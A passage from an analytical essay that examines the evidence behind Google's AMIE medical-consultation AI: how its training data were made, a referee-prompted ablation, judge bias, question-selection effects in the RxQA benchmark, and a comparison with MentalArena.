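A system can score very well on such a test and still wrongly diagnose many healthy people. Suppose it finds the disease in 95% of ill patients but also diagnoses one in 30% of healthy patients. On the original test cases, it would make about 139 correct diagnoses and one false alarm. Among 100 patients, 20 of them ill, it would make 19 correct diagnoses and 24 false alarms.

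The training method could encourage this mistake. Every simulated case began with a named condition, and the filter kept dialogues in which the doctor found it. This scheme had no obvious place for dialogues in which the doctor correctly reassured a healthy patient.

The researchers responded by adding ten cases, nine of them without a new disease, such as a patient whose constipation had already cleared up. AMIE again appeared to do better than the doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine cases are far too few to rule out frequent false alarms. Even if AMIE had handled all nine correctly, its true error rate on such patients could have been as high as 28%.

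### A larger model writes the training data

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin and colleagues (2026) extended AMIE from a single consultation to three successive visits. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a newer and smaller Google model, and used the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to write, criticise and filter the simulated dialogues. This is closer to a small model learning from a larger one in the same family than to a model learning from its own output.

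The team also found that some of the simulated dialogues from the first AMIE contained no recommendations for the patient. The original critic was supposed to assess whether the doctor offered the right treatment, and the moderator was supposed to end the conversation only after the doctor had given a plan or someone had said goodbye, but neither reliably prevented the omission.

Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote both these dialogues and the real transcripts. For a real consultation, it first outlined what the doctor and patient had discussed, then turned the outline into a text chat. Its instructions were to preserve the clinical facts but make the doctor warmer and better organised, and the patient's messages short and free of jargon. The rewritten chats were easier to learn from but no longer accurately recorded how patients talk. The real transcripts had been the main source of human conversation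 in the first AMIE, so rewriting them weakened one of the system's links to real patients.

For the new three-visit dialogues, Gemini started with a patient and a disease, outlined each visit, and then wrote both sides of each conversation in one go. In the 2024 version, the doctor's prompt contained nothing about the case. This time, Gemini had the diagnosis when it wrote the doctor's questions, with instructions to write as if the doctor didn't know it. The questions may therefore be better chosen than they would be if the diagnosis were really unknown. Gemini then criticised and revised each draft.

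The final filter checked each dialogue for invented facts, bad behaviour, good behaviour and formatting errors, and rejected any that failed a check. Asking separately about good and bad behaviour offers some protection against a judge that tends to answer "yes", but much less against a medical mistake that the judge fails to detect.

After fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on 2,043 comparisons based on human experts and 2,440 judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In most of the human comparisons, the preferred answer was the one an expert had written. Experts' answers about heart disease were shorter than AMIE's, so the researchers rewrote AMIE's answers in the experts' style to make it harder for the reward model to learn a preference for style alone. Gemini's comparisons were more exposed to bias, because in 2,184 of them it chose between a reply from AMIE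 and one it had written itself, and could favor its own.

### What an ablation revealed

In the new study, AMIE and 21 primary care doctors each managed 100 simulated cases over three visits, again with patient actors. Specialists rated AMIE's plan as appropriate overall in 95% of first visits, and the doctors' plans in 72%. But AMIE now had a different base model, new training data and a separate planning component, so it is unclear what produced the result.

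In *Peer Review File, Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), a referee said readers couldn't tell whether AMIE's abilities came from better general models or from the medical additions. The referee asked for an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes, and *Nature*'s editor backed the request.

The researchers repeated the study entirely in simulation, with Gemini 2.5 Flash both playing the patients and judging the results. The researchers tested three models, each with a plain prompt and with different parts of the AMIE system. The full system added step-by-step reasoning and a planning component that consulted clinical guidelines. The table gives the percentage of 300 visits that the judge rated favourably.

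| Quality | Gemini 1.5 Flash, plain prompt | After AMIE's training, plain prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, full system | After AMIE's training, full system | Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Asks about medication | 90.7 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Most likely diagnosis | 87.7 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 96.0 |
| Appropriate management plan | 77.7 | 69.7 | 79.0 | 72.3 | 95.0 |
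| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67.0 | 59.0 | 82.3 | 73.0 | 91.3 |

AMIE's training made the model better at taking a history, had almost no effect on its most likely diagnosis and made its management plans worse, even though the system was designed to manage disease. The trained model's plans scored lower in all four set-ups that the researchers tried, so the decline is unlikely to be specific to one configuration. Liévin and colleagues suggest that training may have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions, which the rest of the system depended on. They said they chose the trained model because good conversation with the actors was crucial to the study.

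The ablation tests all of AMIE's medical training together, so it can't separate the effect of simulated dialogues from that of rewritten transcripts, exam questions or reinforcement learning. It therefore doesn't prove that the simulated data harmed the plans. But it does show that the finished system can succeed in a trial even if training made an important part of it worse.

With only a plain prompt, the newer general model did better on every quality in the table. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, since copies of it played both the patient and the judge. The comparison between trained and untrained versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash is less vulnerable to that problem, because neither version was the judge.

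### How the researchers changed their claims

The researchers first put the ablation in the appendix and presented it as support for their design, with some trade-offs. The referee replied that the ablation received "almost no attention in the main manuscript" even though it called central claims into question. If Gemini 2.5 Flash could outperform the trained system, perhaps neither the medical training nor the elaborate system was necessary.

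The researchers then added a discussion of the results to the paper, conceding that the ablation cast doubt on the need for some of the training and extra components as general models improve. They maintained that their system had helped with the models available at the time, and described the evaluation method as a more lasting contribution. The referee accepted the revision. Cheng-Kuang Wu, another referee, concluded that the gains appeared to come mainly from newer base models.

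A third referee had doubts about the human comparison because, in one of two sample cases, a doctor had diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis without asking enough questions. The referee thought a real doctor would not do this. The researchers replied that doctors' performance varies in practice too. They agreed to release all 120 scenarios with AMIE's responses, but they couldn't release all the doctors' responses without a new agreement with each doctor. Outsiders will therefore be able to inspect AMIE's responses more thoroughly than the doctors'.

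While developing the planning component described in the same paper, Liévin and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare its plans with plans written by experts. Gemini chose the generated plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the quality being judged, and even the simplest version of the planner won easily. The team acknowledges that such judges tend to favour synthetic text. They used the scores mainly to rank different versions of the planner, which is safer as long as the bias affects all versions equally.

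### Test questions that the base model wrote

The evaluation also used self-generated data. To test knowledge of medicines, the team built RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions based on official drug information from the United States and Britain. Gemini 1.5 Flash, AMIE's base model, wrote the questions, and pharmacists revised them. AMIE scored higher than primary care doctors on the harder questions and about the same on the easier ones.

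Wu asked whether Gemini might write questions that it was especially good at answering. The researchers gave several reasons to think this was not a serious problem. They removed questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash could answer without the drug information. The pharmacists chose the correct answers without seeing the model's choice. Models from other companies also did well, which would be surprising if the questions strongly favoured Google's models.

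Without the drug information, GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the American questions and a newer AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.0%. With the information, both scored 76.3%. AMIE had to find the relevant documents itself, while GPT-5 received them in its prompt.

These are good answers to the charge of favouritism, and the pharmacists' choices are an outside check. But removing the questions that Gemini could answer creates a different bias. The remaining questions are ones that Gemini did badly on, so any other model will tend to look better by comparison. Without the drug information, the original AMIE scored 59.0% on the American questions and the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48.1%. Some of that 10.9-point gap may come from how the team selected the questions rather than from AMIE's training. With the drug information, the gap was three points, which could be chance.

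### Real patients met an AMIE without medical training

In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues reported a study in which AMIE interviewed 100 patients before their clinic appointments. According to Liévin and colleagues' summary, human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety between AMIE's management plans and the doctors'.

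The study is the strongest evidence so far that AMIE can talk safely to real patients under supervision. But it had no comparison group for the conversations, and 100 conversations without an intervention are still compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 3%.

The clinic study provides no evidence for self-generated training data, because the AMIE it tested had no medical fine-tuning and had not trained on simulated consultations. It was a general model with instructions and extra components. The 2024 AMIE, which was trained with the self-play loop, was a different system with the same name, so the clinic study does not support that loop. If anything, the study adds to the evidence from the ablation that a good general model may no longer need such training.

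### How MentalArena compares

MentalArena, the mental health system in which one model plays both therapist and patient, had a weaker check during training than the first version of AMIE. AMIE's filter compared the doctor's diagnosis with a disease chosen in advance, while in MentalArena the simulated patient chose the diagnosis and treatment.

AMIE's trial compared the system with human doctors, which can't show the effect of any one training method. MentalArena's evaluation comes closer to measuring what self-play adds, because it compared the same model before and after training. It found a large gain on written questions.

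| System | What decided whether a diagnosis was right in training | Main comparison | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, 2024 | A disease chosen in advance | AMIE against 20 doctors, judged by actors and specialists | Whether self-play contributed to the result |
| AMIE, 2026 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the disease in the case description | With and without medical training, in simulation | Which part of the training helped or harmed |
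| MentalArena | The simulated patient | The same model before and after training, on written questions | Whether it would treat real patients better |

MentalArena's gain still does not prove that its simulated treatments were sound. A model can score higher on written questions by improving its recall and answer format, without becoming a better therapist. The experiments with random rewards in mathematics showed that such improvements can be large even when the training signal carries no information.

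A direct test for medical conversations would compare three copies of one model, all given the same amount of training. The first would learn only from real data, the second from real data and simulated dialogues without critique, and the third from real data and simulated dialogues after critique. Specialists would judge the consultations without knowing which copy had taken part, and the patients would include healthy people and people with limited English.

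Such a test would need many consultations because the differences may be small. Researchers would need about 900 consultations for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 85%, or fewer if every copy saw the same cases. AMIE's first trial had 159 cases. Simulated patients make larger trials practical, but the result then depends again on how accurately a model imitates patients.
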